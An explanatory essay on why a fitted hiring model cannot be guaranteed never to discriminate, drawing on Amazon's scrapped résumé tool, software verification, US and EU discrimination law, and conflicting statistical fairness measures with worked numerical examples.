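# Why a hiring model cannot be guaranteed never to discriminate

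## What a guarantee about a hiring model would require

A hiring model is a function that scores or selects job applicants. Its behaviour comes from data instead of rules a programmer wrote. Employers use such models to rank résumés, decide whom to interview and reject applicants. Because the law restricts discrimination on grounds such as sex, race, age and disability, employers are often asked to guarantee that the model will never discriminate. Amazon's attempt to build a hiring model helps show why that guarantee is hard to give.

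*Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, describes programs that an Amazon team began writing in 2014 to read résumés and give each candidate one to five stars. The team built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and trained each to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. Those résumés covered ten years, and most came from men. By 2015 Amazon had realised that the ratings for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women's colleges. They gave little weight to skills common among IT applicants, such as writing code, and favoured verbs like "executed" and "captured", which appear more often on male engineers' résumés.

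Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to the terms it had found. Dastin's sources said this was no guarantee against the models sorting candidates in some other way that could prove discriminatory. By the start of 2017 the company had disbanded the team.

Bias was only one reason the project ended. The models also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, almost at random, and executives lost hope. Amazon told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. The account relies on five anonymous sources and gives no pass rates for men and women, so an outsider cannot tell how large the bias was. It still matters here because the engineers who built the models could remove a fault once they had found it but could not say whether others remained.

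### Written rules and fitted models

Makers of older hiring software are in a somewhat different position. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes employers who set minimum qualifications for a job and use software to reject everyone who lacks them. Suppose an employer wants a software developer, and a programmer writes a rule that passes any applicant who knows Java, has at least two years' experience, and has no employment gap longer than twelve months.

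Somebody chose each condition. A critic who dislikes the condition about gaps can find and delete that line, and say exactly whom the change affects, namely applicants who meet the other two conditions and have a long gap. The rule can still be unfair, since the condition about gaps may well exclude parents who stayed at home with small children, who are more often women. The chapter adds that programmers make mistakes when they turn a policy into code, and use their own judgement where the policy is vague. But the rule is short enough for a person to read and argue about.

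A fitted model for the same job starts from records of past applicants. In an invented example, the records cover 1,000 applicants, 900 men and 100 women. The employer hired 190 of them, or 19 per cent. A very simple fitting procedure gives each term a weight equal to the percentage hired among applicants whose résumés contain it, minus the 19 per cent hired overall.

| Term | Résumés with the term | Hired | Percentage hired | Weight |
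|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 900 | 171 | 19 | 0 |
| executed | 300 | 66 | 22 | +3 |
| women's | 40 | 4 | 10 | −9 |

A new applicant's score is the sum of the weights of the terms on their résumé. An applicant who lists "Java" and "executed" scores 3. If the same résumé also mentions a women's chess club, it scores −6. Nobody chose that nine-point penalty; it came from the subtraction. Java, which the job needs, adds nothing to the score because nearly everyone lists it and those who do fare no better than the rest.

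Suppose the employer makes Amazon's edit and sets the weight of "women's" to zero, but 285 of the 300 résumés with "executed" came from men. About 32 per cent of the men and 15 per cent of the women then use "executed", so it adds 0.95 points to the average man's score and 0.45 to the average woman's. The word is a proxy, an input that carries information about a protected characteristic without naming it. The employer could set its weight to zero too, and do the same for other words, but the model has 50,000 terms, and men and women will use a great many of them at slightly different rates.

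Dastin does not describe Amazon's fitting method, but practical methods are more elaborate than the toy model's and harder to inspect. In the toy model the weights add up, so a patient reader can see everything the model does. Many real models combine their inputs, so that one term matters only when others are present. Mark MacCarthy, a fellow at Georgetown Law's institute for technology policy, told HR Brew, a trade publication, that these interactions can be enormously complicated and may make no intuitive sense to researchers. To remove a bias, engineers then change one thing after another to see what helps, which he called "experimentation and fiddling".

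Employers have a good reason to use models that learn from examples, even though these models leave them without a written rule to check. For some decades, programmers tried to write down the reasoning of human experts as explicit rules. According to the chapter, this failed partly because people cannot always explain how they reach their judgements. It proved easier to collect examples of the judgements and let an algorithm find a way to reproduce them.

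### Specification, testing, verification and validation

A guarantee about a program requires a specification, which is a statement of required behaviour exact enough to decide whether any given behaviour complies. The three conditions of the hiring rule are a specification. "Treat applicants fairly" is not, because two reasonable people can disagree about whether the same decision complies.

Testing means running a system on chosen or sampled inputs and judging the outputs. Verification means proving that a system meets its specification for every input the specification covers. Engineers often use the word for any check against requirements, including tests, but the narrow sense is the one that matters for guarantees. Validation means checking that the specification captures what people need. In 1984 the software engineer Barry Boehm distinguished validation from verification with two questions,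 which the textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* repeats: "am I building the right product?" for validation and "am I building the product right?" for verification.

The hiring rule is small enough to verify completely. Suppose the application form records Java as yes or no, experience in whole years from 0 to 50, and a long gap as yes or no. That allows 2 × 51 × 2 = 204 different applications, of which 49 should pass. A tester can run all 204 in a moment. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that when a function has a finite set of inputs, testing every one proves it correct, so these 204 tests would be enough to verify the rule.

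Boehm's other question stays open, and more runs of the program will not close it. Suppose the employer's specification for non-discrimination is that two applicants who differ only in sex must get the same result. The form does not ask for sex, so the rule complies in all 204 cases. Suppose instead that women must pass at about the same rate as men. If more of the women who apply have long gaps, the rule may fail. The table of 204 outputs is the same under both specifications, and the verdicts can be opposite. (The law and the research literature offer several more candidates.)

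Trying every input also quickly becomes impossible as the number of inputs grows. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) considered a computer at his university with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2^54 such multiplications, and although each took only some tens of microseconds, he calculated that trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. A résumé model has far more possible inputs. If it registers only whether each of 50,000 terms is present, it has 2^50,000 of them, a number with about 15,000 digits. Most are gibberish that no applicant would send, but there are still far too many plausible ones to try.

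A guarantee about a hiring model has to cover every possible input, even though nearly all of them will never occur. Dijkstra explained why using the example of a multiplication circuit. The circuit would perform practically none of the possible multiplications in its working life, but its users still wanted every one to be right because they couldn't know in advance which few they would need. An employer is in much the same position with next year's applicants.

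A tester who treats the mechanism as a black box, looking only at its inputs and outputs, can only test a sample of cases and may miss whole classes of critical ones. "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs," Dijkstra said at a software engineering conference in Rome (NATO, 1969).

Alan Perlis, another computer scientist in Rome, disagreed. He argued that much of the complexity of programs is spurious and that a number of well-chosen, well-studied test cases would be enough to test them. He has a point about the hiring rule. A tester who knows that the program compares experience with the number two can try one year and two years and skip most of the other values. But the tester knows this from reading the program, which is what Dijkstra wanted people to do. Nobody can say which few résumés would represent all the others for a model with thousands of interacting weights. In the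 same NATO report, Peter Lucas described a case that supports Dijkstra. Neither the writers of a compiler (a program that translates code for the machine) nor the product tests had found an error in it, and it was found when someone tried to prove the mechanism correct. Lucas said nobody knows how often such errors turn up in practice.

### Three claims that sound alike

People who sell or buy hiring models can mean quite different things when they call a model unbiased.

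People who guarantee a hiring model may mean that it never discriminates against any applicant. In April 2021, the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, issued guidance that used such a promise as its example of exaggeration: a developer tells clients that its product will provide "100% unbiased hiring decisions", although the data behind it lacked racial or gender diversity. The agency warned that the result might be deception, discrimination and an enforcement action. The promise has the form "for every application *x* that could reach the model, the model's treatment of *x* complies with specification *S*", so a single counterexample refutes it. If *S* concerns the pass rates of groups, *x* has to stand for a whole pool of applicants, but the form is the same.

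A guarantee may mean that the model discriminates at a rate below some figure, say in fewer than one application in 1,000. This can be a good claim, and evidence can support it, but it would still allow an employer with a million applications to discriminate against 999 people. The claim also has to name a population, since a model can treat last year's applicants acceptably and do worse with a different group. MacCarthy told HR Brew that a vendor able to show its technology "reasonably free of bias" would have a great selling point. That phrase seems to be a claim of this kind, but it doesn't give a rate.

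Or they may mean that somebody looked for discrimination and found none. This describes only the search, and it can be true whether somebody carefully audited thousands of applications or carelessly audited ten.

Only a promise about every applicant is a guarantee. If that promise holds, the rate of discrimination is zero and a sound test will find none. But a model can have a low rate of discrimination, or pass an audit cleanly, and still discriminate against some applicants. With suitable assumptions about how the testers drew their sample, statistics can turn a clean audit into an upper limit on the rate. That limit is useful, but it stays above zero, so it does not guarantee that the model never discriminates.

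A guarantee therefore needs an exact statement of the property and a way to cover every case. An attempt can meet only one of these requirements, or meet both for the wrong property. The 204 applications completely covered the hiring rule, but the meaning of discrimination remained in dispute. With the toy model, the statement "the word 'women's' never changes a score" is exact, and setting one weight to zero makes it true of every possible résumé. This guarantees that the word has no effect, but it doesn't guarantee what people wanted, which was that the model never discriminates against women.

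To guarantee that a hiring model never discriminates, someone would need a specification of discrimination that settles every case and a way to show that the model meets it in every case. No one has written a specification that captures everything people mean by discrimination. A fitted model gets its behaviour from data, not from a specification, so the fitting process does not ensure that the model meets one. Tests cover only some cases, under the conditions of the test. A proof can cover every case, but only for a property that someone has written down. If these claims are true, nobody can guarantee that a fitted hiring model will never discriminate.

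## What non-discrimination means in law and in formulas

Legislatures and courts have defined unlawful discrimination, and statisticians have written formulas for non-discrimination that a computer can check. The legal definitions leave some of the decisive questions to a judge. The formulas are mostly exact, but except in special cases, a model that satisfies some of them will violate others.

### Treatment and impact

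In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers with 15 or more employees to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Other statutes cover age and disability. Title VII allows two kinds of claim. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, and the claimant generally has to prove a discriminatory motive. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages one group more than others, without a sufficient business reason.

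The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which Black employees sued their employer. The Court held that Title VII prohibits an exclusionary practice if the employer cannot show that it is related to job performance, even if the employer never meant to discriminate.

EU law has a similar pair of concepts, which *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) explains. Direct discrimination is adverse treatment based on a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination occurs when an "apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. An employer can justify indirect discrimination by showing that it used necessary and proportionate means to pursue a legitimate aim. The UK's Equality Act 2010 defines both concepts in nearly the same way. Direct discrimination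 is close to disparate treatment, but an EU or UK claimant does not have to prove a bad motive.

The hiring rule's condition about employment gaps doesn't mention sex, so a woman who objects to it would have to argue disparate impact. The same is mostly true of fitted models, because a claimant would struggle to prove a motive behind a weight that came from data. Wachter and colleagues expect direct discrimination by automated systems to be rare and think the main danger is indirect discrimination that is widespread and hard to notice.

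### The steps of an impact claim

According to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces Title VII, the burden of proof shifts between the applicant and the employer. A rejected applicant who challenges the condition about employment gaps must first prove, usually with statistics, that it has a substantial adverse impact on women. The employer must then prove that the condition is "job-related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Even if the employer succeeds, the applicant can win by showing that another practice would meet the employer's needs with less impact and that the employer refused to adopt it.

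Showing the disparity takes more than arithmetic, because someone has to decide whom to count. For example, the gap condition may exclude 10 per cent of all women who apply but 25 per cent of those who know Java and have two years' experience. The employer can challenge the claimant's figures or present its own, and the judge has to decide which figures to accept.

Job-relatedness needs more judgement. A long gap might predict that a developer's skills are out of date, but someone has to decide how accurate that prediction must be and how outdated is too outdated. In 1999 a US appeals court faced a similar question in a dispute over how the cut-off score on a transit authority's entrance examination affected women. Mansmann, in *Catherine Natsu Lanning v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority*, held that such a cut-off must measure the minimum qualifications needed to do the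 job successfully. The authority asked the Supreme Court to review that standard, and the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* opposed the request. The parties disagreed about what "business necessity" requires of a cut-off, so a program cannot look up the answer.

US guidelines tell an employer with two "substantially equally valid" procedures to use the one with less adverse impact. An employer validates a test by showing, for instance, that its scores predict job performance. If one test has a correlation of 0.30 with job performance and another has 0.27 and much less adverse impact, somebody has to decide whether the two are substantially equally valid. The search for a less discriminatory alternative is also hard to finish with fitted models, because an engineer can fit another model in an afternoon and nobody can list all the models the employer might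 have used.

### The four-fifths rule

The best-known number in US discrimination law is four-fifths, from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who pass, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest group's rate. Enforcement agencies generally treat an impact ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, and generally do not treat a higher ratio as evidence of it (EEOC, 2024).

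The guidelines allow exceptions to the four-fifths rule in both directions. If 5 of 10 men pass and 3 of 10 women do, the impact ratio is 0.6, but one more successful woman would raise it to 0.8. Agencies may disregard a low ratio when it comes from small numbers and is not statistically significant. If 50,000 of 100,000 men pass and 42,000 of 100,000 women do, the ratio of 0.84 satisfies the rule, but 8,000 fewer women than men have passed. Agencies may still find adverse impact when a difference is both statistically and practically significant.

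The people who apply also affect the ratio. An employer that recruits unusually widely among women may attract more female applicants who lack the qualifications, which lowers the ratio. An employer that discourages women from applying may raise the ratio, because only the most determined and best qualified apply. Under the guidelines, agencies should take both possibilities into account. They should also look first at the whole selection process, and usually leave its parts alone if the whole shows no adverse impact. A hiring model that screens out women can therefore escape attention if later interviews make up the difference.

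The four-fifths rule helps an agency decide which cases to examine, but it does not define discrimination. An employer with a ratio of 0.6 may have a good justification, and one with a ratio of 0.95 may have rejected a particular woman because of her sex. The rule is also not very reliable for choosing cases. *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact* (Roth, Bobko and Switzer, 2006) reports simulations in which the rule often indicated adverse impact even though the groups did not differ in the underlying population.

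Software vendors have nevertheless built the rule into their products. Sánchez-Monedero, Dencik and Edwards (2020), in *What does it mean to 'solve' the problem of discrimination in hiring?*, studied public documents about three hiring systems used in the UK. Pymetrics, a US vendor that assesses applicants with games, had published software that checks for a ratio of at least 0.8. HireVue, which automates video interviews, also took its measure of bias from the EEOC. Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues warn that such products apply US ideas of discrimination in countries with different laws.

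Their own illustration misreads the rule. They describe 1,000 successful candidates, of whom 350, 320 and 330 belong to three groups, divide 320 by 350 to get 0.91, and conclude that the procedure meets the EEOC's legal requirements. But the rule compares selection rates, not numbers of successful candidates. If 700 people from the first group applied and 1,600 from the second, the selection rates are 50 and 20 per cent and the ratio is 0.4. Even if the ratio of the rates were 0.91, that would show only that agencies would not usually treat the figures as evidence of adverse impact.

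(The EEOC is now withdrawing the interpretive parts of the guidelines, according to the National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026), although liability for impact comes from Title VII itself and would remain.)

### Why European law has no threshold to program

Wachter and colleagues searched the decisions of the EU's Court of Justice and of national courts for a usable test. They mostly found phrases such as "considerably more" and "far more" rather than the numbers a programmer would want. A few decisions include figures. In one case the Court found indirect discrimination where 80 per cent of the people affected were women. In another, an Advocate General, who advises the Court, thought 60 per cent would probably be too few. The Court has also accepted that a smaller disparity can be enough if it persists over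 a long period.

The *Seymour-Smith* case of 1999 shows how much depends on which figures a court compares. UK workers needed two years' employment before they could claim unfair dismissal, and 77.4 per cent of men but only 68.9 per cent of women met this condition. The Court thought the difference too small to show indirect discrimination. Women's rate was 89 per cent of men's, which would also satisfy the four-fifths rule. An equally correct comparison uses the people who failed the condition, 22.6 per cent of men and 31.1 per cent of women, and shows that women were about 38 per cent more likely to fail.

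The choice of comparison group can be just as uncertain. Wachter and colleagues take Amazon's hiring model as an example. A court could compare everyone who applied, only the qualified applicants, or even global populations, on the argument that Amazon's job advertisements reach the whole world. Sometimes a court needs no statistics. Germany once required only men to do military service, and the Court of Justice found it obvious that a preference for applicants who had served would disadvantage women.

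Wachter and colleagues conclude from such cases that fairness cannot be automated under EU law. Judges decide case by case how far the disputed rule reaches, which groups to compare, how serious a harm must be, what evidence to admit and whether the employer's justification is good enough. Lawmakers left these questions open on purpose, and the answers depend on local history and politics. Wachter and colleagues argue that a developer who fixes a threshold in code is making a decision that only judges and regulators have the democratic legitimacy to make. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) adds that computer scientists and lawyers both tend to leave their moral assumptions unstated, which makes it hard to tell when a metric and a legal test agree.

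The argument convincingly explains why a developer cannot derive a complete specification from current EU law, but it is less convincing as a claim that nobody should ever set a numerical threshold. A legislature could adopt one, and it would have the democratic legitimacy that a developer lacks. The threshold would probably need exceptions, as the four-fifths rule does, and applying them would again require judgement.

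Wachter and colleagues also acknowledge that a number can be useful without settling the case. They propose that developers routinely report conditional demographic disparity. Within each set of people who are alike in some relevant respect, this measure compares a protected group's share of those who succeeded with its share of those who failed.

Their example is a set of graduate admissions figures from the University of California, Berkeley. In the six departments they tabulate, 44 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women were admitted, an impact ratio of about 0.7. Yet women had the higher admission rate in four of the six. About half the men had applied to the two departments that admitted most of their applicants, but only 7 per cent of the women had. Applying the four-fifths rule to these figures would show adverse impact on women overall, but on men in the department that admitted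 82 per cent of women and 62 per cent of men.

An employer could make the same comparison by job applied for, and a court would learn something from it. But someone still has to choose what to hold constant. If an auditor compares men and women only among applicants with long employment gaps, the hiring rule rejects all of them and the disparity disappears, because the auditor has held constant the very thing the claimant objects to. Wachter and colleagues accept this limit. They want the measure to give judges common evidence and developers an early warning, and they leave the choice of conditions and thresholds to the courts.

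An agreed measure can also rule out some bad arguments. In some cases, European courts have looked only at who makes up most of the disadvantaged group. Wachter and colleagues imagine a company with 100 white employees and 10 Black employees, whose policy harms all 10 Black employees and 10 of the white employees. The company passes that test because Black people are not a majority of those harmed. Comparing rates exposes the problem, since the policy harms 100 per cent of Black employees and 10 per cent of white employees.

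### Five measures of fairness

*50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) traces most of the non-discrimination formulas that engineers use today to the decade after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, when Americans were asking whether employment and college tests discriminated. The formulas below treat the model's output as pass or fail. An applicant counts as qualified if he or she meets the employer's measure of success, such as a good rating after a year in the job. The base rate is the share of a group's applicants who are qualified.

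**Equal selection rates** require the same share of each group to pass:

selection rate = applicants who pass ÷ all applicants

Engineers also call this demographic parity. Richard Darlington, an early researcher on test fairness, wrote down a version in 1971. The measure needs no data on who is qualified, which helps because such data are often poor or missing. For the same reason, it cannot detect an employer who picks the best-qualified men and then picks the same share of women at random.

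**Equal true positive rates** require the same share of each group's qualified applicants to pass:

true positive rate (TPR) = qualified applicants who pass ÷ all qualified applicants

Equality of opportunity requires that qualified applicants have the same chance of being selected whatever group they belong to. Nancy Cole proposed this standard in 1973, and computer scientists reintroduced it under its current name in 2016. It places no limits on how unqualified applicants are treated. Checking it requires knowing how many rejected applicants were qualified, but an employer only sees how the people it hires perform.

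**Equal precision** requires the same share of those who pass in each group to be qualified:

precision, or positive predictive value (PPV) = qualified applicants who pass ÷ all applicants who pass

Robert Linn described this measure in 1973 without recommending it. If precision is equal, applicants who pass are equally likely to be qualified, whichever group they come from. But the measure doesn't count qualified people who fail. A model that passes 400 men, 300 of them qualified, and 4 women, 3 of them qualified, has a precision of 75 per cent for both, even if it fails hundreds of other qualified women.

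All three measures compare averages, which can hide differences between smaller groups. For example, a model might assess 100 white men, 100 white women, 100 Black men and 100 Black women. If it selects every white man and every Black woman but rejects every white woman and every Black man, its selection rate is 50 per cent for men, women, white people and Black people.

**Individual fairness** avoids averages by requiring a model to treat similar people similarly. Robert Guion, an industrial psychologist, gave a version for hiring in 1966. He called it unfair discrimination when people with equal probabilities of success on the job have unequal probabilities of being hired. In 2012 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues gave the idea a general mathematical form. If *f*(*x*) is the probability that the model passes applicant *x*, then for every pair of applicants *x* and *y*

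|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)| ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*)

where *d* measures how different the two applicants are for the purposes of the job. If *d* is 0.05, their chances of passing can differ by at most five percentage points.

The formula is exact once somebody chooses *d*, but choosing it is most of the difficulty. Suppose two developers have the same skills, but one spent the last fourteen months at home with a baby. An employer who thinks gaps matter will put them far apart, and the formula then allows the model to treat them very differently. Guion's version measures similarity by the probability of success, but he recognised that nobody can observe this probability. An employer has to estimate it with another model, which may have its own faults. A model can also satisfy the formula by rejecting everyone.

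**Counterfactual fairness**, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, asks what the model would have done if the same person had belonged to another group. Write *A* for the group, *X* for the rest of the application and *D* for the model's decision. For an applicant with *X* = *x* and *A* = *a*, and for any other group *a*′, the measure requires

P(*D* would be "pass" if *A* were *a* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*) = P(*D* would be "pass" if *A* were *a*′ | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*)

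This is more demanding than changing "female" to "male" on the form and rerunning the model, because sex also affects other things in an application. If the woman with the fourteen-month gap had been a man, she might not have had the gap, so the hiring rule could fail this measure even though it never sees the applicant's sex. Calculating the answer requires a causal model of how sex affects careers, and two engineers can fit different causal models to the same data and reach opposite verdicts. It is also unclear how much of an applicant's life could differ before they would be a different person.

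### Why the measures conflict

A hiring model usually cannot satisfy several measures of non-discrimination at once, though an employer might reasonably demand that. In 2016 Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan showed that risk scores, including those used in criminal justice, have this limitation. The same mathematics applies to hiring.

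One more rate is necessary. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unqualified applicants who pass. Take a group of *N* applicants with base rate *p*. It has *pN* qualified members, of whom TPR × *pN* pass, and (1 − *p*)*N* unqualified members, of whom FPR × (1 − *p*)*N* pass. Precision is the qualified share of everyone who passes, so among those who pass the ratio of unqualified to qualified people is (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV. This gives

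[FPR × (1 − *p*)] ÷ [TPR × *p*] = (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV

and, after rearranging,

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same precision and true positive rate, the last two terms are the same for both. The first term depends only on the base rate, so if the base rates differ, the false positive rates must differ too, unless the middle term is zero. Better engineering cannot change this, because the equation follows from counting the same applicants in two ways.

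Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two groups. In group A, 50 per cent are qualified, and in group B, 30 per cent are. The model has a precision of 75 per cent and a true positive rate of 60 per cent for both groups.

In group A, 500 people are qualified and 300 of them pass. Those 300 are 75 per cent of the 400 who pass, so 100 unqualified people also pass. The group has 500 unqualified applicants, which makes its false positive rate 20 per cent. In group B, 300 people are qualified and 180 of them pass, along with 60 of the 700 unqualified applicants, for a false positive rate of 8.6 per cent. An unqualified applicant in group A is therefore more than twice as likely to pass as one in group B.

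The selection rates are 40 and 24 per cent, so group B's impact ratio is 0.6, well below the four-fifths threshold. An engineer could change how the model treats group B to equalise a different measure. The table shows the trade-offs of each choice, with the true positive rate held at 60 per cent throughout.

| | Passed | Qualified among them | Precision | False positive rate | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
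|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 400 | 300 | 75% | 20% | 40% | 1.0 |
| Group B with equal precision | 240 | 180 | 75% | 8.6% | 24% | 0.6 |
| Group B with equal false positive rate | 320 | 180 | 56% | 20% | 32% | 0.8 |
| Group B with equal selection rate | 400 | 180 | 45% | 31.4% | 40% | 1.0 |

Each row treats the groups equally in some sense, but each is open to objection. With equal precision, group B gets far fewer interviews. With equal selection rates, more than half of the group B applicants who pass are unqualified, and an unqualified applicant from group A is less likely to pass than one from group B.

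In the 1970s, the educational psychologist Robert Thorndike proposed another standard, under which the ratio of people who pass to people who are qualified should be the same for each group. With equal precision, the ratio is 0.8 for both groups (400 ÷ 500 for group A and 240 ÷ 300 for group B). The model is therefore fair to group B by Thorndike's measure, even though it shows adverse impact on that group under the four-fifths rule.

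Darlington found a conflict of this kind in 1971, as Hutchinson and Mitchell describe. He compared definitions of fairness by the correlation each allowed between group membership and test score. If the correlation between group and job success is 0.2, and the correlation between test score and job success is 0.5, one definition requires the correlation between group and score to be 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4. Thorndike's requires 0.2, a third requires 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and equal average scores require zero. A test can therefore meet only one of the four definitions. The first three agree if the test predicts success perfectly or if success has no correlation with group.

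The modern result has much the same two exceptions, and employers can seldom count on either. The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal, because the first term of the equation is then the same for both groups. It also disappears if prediction is perfect, because then nobody unqualified passes and both false positive rates are zero. For a pass-or-fail model, it is enough that nobody unqualified passes, even if some qualified people fail.

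Perfect prediction would not produce equal selection rates either. Rearranging the definitions gives

selection rate = *p* × TPR ÷ PPV

so when precision and true positive rates are equal, the impact ratio is simply the ratio of the base rates. Here that is 30 ÷ 50 = 0.6. A perfect model would pass 50 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B, and its impact ratio would still be 0.6.

### How far approximation helps

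A good reply to the theorem is that it concerns exact equality, and nobody needs the rates to match exactly. If the base rates were 50 and 45 per cent instead of 50 and 30, the same model would have false positive rates of 20 and 16.4 per cent and an impact ratio of 0.9. Many employers, and perhaps many courts, would accept those differences.

Better prediction also narrows the gap between the groups' false positive rates. With the original base rates but a precision and a true positive rate of 95 per cent in both groups, the false positive rates are 5 per cent for group A and 2.1 per cent for group B. Even a mediocre model can avoid a large gap on any one measure by allowing smaller gaps on all three. If it passes 375 people from group A, 290 of them qualified, and 275 from group B, 190 of them qualified, the groups differ by less than nine percentage points in each of precision, true positive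 rate and false positive rate.

Allowing approximate equality helps less with selection rates. In the last example, the impact ratio is 0.73, still below four-fifths. A specification of approximate equality also needs a tolerance. A nine-point gap may be acceptable in a first screening that passes most applicants but unacceptable in a final decision. The theorem is therefore less of an obstacle to building a decent model than people sometimes suggest, but someone still has to choose the measures and set a limit on inequality in each.

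Testing researchers reached a similar point half a century ago. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, work on formulas for test fairness seems to have halted soon after 1976, with researchers increasingly saying that each formula contained a value judgement that mathematics could not settle. In 2001, Cole wrote that the research had not produced a generally agreed way to determine whether a test is fair.

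The base rates themselves may also be wrong. Thorndike objected that earlier work had assumed the measure of success was "perfectly relevant, reliable and unbiased". If supervisors had wrongly given poor ratings to 200 good workers in group B, the true base rate would be 50 per cent in both groups and the measures would not have to conflict. The employer's records would still show 30 per cent, and the engineer could not tell from the calculation that this figure was wrong.

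### Whether correcting for impact is unequal treatment

An employer who sees an impact ratio of 0.6 may want to change the model until the ratio rises. Poe (2023) argues in *Why Fair Automated Hiring Systems Breach EU Non-Discrimination Law* that this is likely to be unlawful. If group B really has a lower base rate, then equalising outcomes means overvaluing group B's qualifications and undervaluing group A's. The employer would be favouring some applicants because of their group, in order to avoid a disparity that may have been lawful.

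Poe relies on three decisions of the Court of Justice about sex and public employment:

- In *Kalanke* (1995), a German law automatically preferred a woman to an equally qualified man wherever women were underrepresented. The Court rejected it because it gave women absolute and unconditional priority.
- In *Marschall* (1997), the Court allowed a similar preference because officials had to assess each candidate objectively and could override it if something about the man tilted the balance.
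- In *Abrahamsson* (2000), a Swedish university had passed over a man for a professorship in favour of a woman with weaker qualifications. The Court rejected the rule that allowed this.

Poe says that a corrected hiring model is worse than the preference in *Marschall* because engineers build the advantage into the scores before anyone compares two candidates, leaving no objective assessment and no separate preference to override. Poe accepts that employers may take softer measures, such as outreach and training, to help an underrepresented group compete.

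This is a serious argument against the equal selection rates row of the table. Someone in group A who would have been selected on qualifications could lose the place to someone less qualified in group B, which is close to what happened in *Abrahamsson*. Poe also says that measures based on error rates or precision would probably be just as unlawful. This seems too strong for precision, because a model can have equal precision without anyone adjusting it for group, and in the worked case equal precision does not help group B.

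Poe's argument also depends on the base rates being right. He describes correction as disregarding real differences in qualification, but a model fitted to past hiring decisions learns whom the employer chose. If the employer undervalued women, raising their scores may bring the model closer to an objective assessment. Poe could answer that an employer should prove the records wrong before correcting them, but the employer may have no better records to check them against.

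Another objection concerns where preference begins. Poe counts voluntarily removing neutral criteria that cause disparate impact as a permitted soft measure. An employer may therefore delete the condition about employment gaps because it excludes too many women. It is hard to see why the employer could not also set the weight of the word "executed" to zero, or choose the less harmful of two equally accurate models. All three changes affect who gets the job and are made for the same reason, but they also keep one rule for everybody, which a lower pass mark for women would not. The decisions Poe cites all concern open preferences for women over men, and he notes that scholars disagree about how far they extend to other characteristics.

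US employers face the same tension. The EEOC's guidelines tell them to look for procedures with less adverse impact, but the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids them to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This rules out Thorndike's remedy of setting a different threshold for each group. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court decided that the city of New Haven had committed disparate treatment when it threw out a promotion examination because too few Black and Hispanic firefighters would have been promoted. The city lacked the required strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact.

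Many engineers prefer a method that falls between deleting a criterion and lowering a pass mark. They use applicants' sex while fitting the model, to find weights that reduce the disparity, and then withhold it when the model scores new applicants. This resembles deleting a criterion because the model applies the same weights to every applicant. But the engineers chose those weights for their effect on women, so Poe would call it preferential treatment. None of the decisions described here concerned a model fitted this way.

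## How a trained model gets its behaviour without a specification

An employer who has chosen a measure of non-discrimination still needs a way to pick good applicants. Nobody can write down the rule for that, because recruiters, like other experts, cannot always explain their judgements. Kästner's textbook *Machine Learning in Production* (2025) compares a function that calculates tax deductions with one that turns speech into text. The description of the tax function can refer to a section of the tax code, which a programmer can follow. The description of the speech function can only give its purpose, which is to return the words spoken in the recording. Kästner says developers use machine learning precisely because they have no specification for such functions. A hiring function also lacks a specification, because "return the best applicants" gives only its purpose.

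### Training a résumé scorer

Training uses examples in place of the missing rule. Suppose an employer has records of 1,000 past applicants for a developer's job, 500 men and 500 women, all equally well qualified. Its recruiters hired 40 per cent of the men and 20 per cent of the women. They ignored hobbies, so they hired applicants who mentioned softball at the same rates, taking 10 of the 25 men and 20 of the 100 women.

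An engineer first turns each résumé into numbers. A real model would have thousands of inputs, but this one has only *s*, which is 1 if the résumé mentions softball and 0 if it doesn't. Each example also needs a label, the answer the model should reproduce. Here the label *y* is 1 if the employer hired the applicant and 0 otherwise. The engineer then chooses a form for the model,

score = *b* + *w* × *s*

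and a loss, which measures how far the scores are from the labels:

loss = average of (score − *y*)² over the 1,000 examples

Training adjusts *b* and *w*, usually in many small steps, until no further change lowers the loss. If softball has no weight, the lowest possible loss is 0.2100, which the model reaches by scoring everyone 0.30, the overall hiring rate. If softball can have a weight, the lowest possible loss is 0.2095, with *b* at 0.309 and *w* at −0.069. These values reproduce the hiring rates in the records, which are 24 per cent for applicants who mentioned softball and 31 per cent for the rest. The trained model scores applicants who mention softball about seven points out of 100 lower because doing so makes the loss very slightly smaller.

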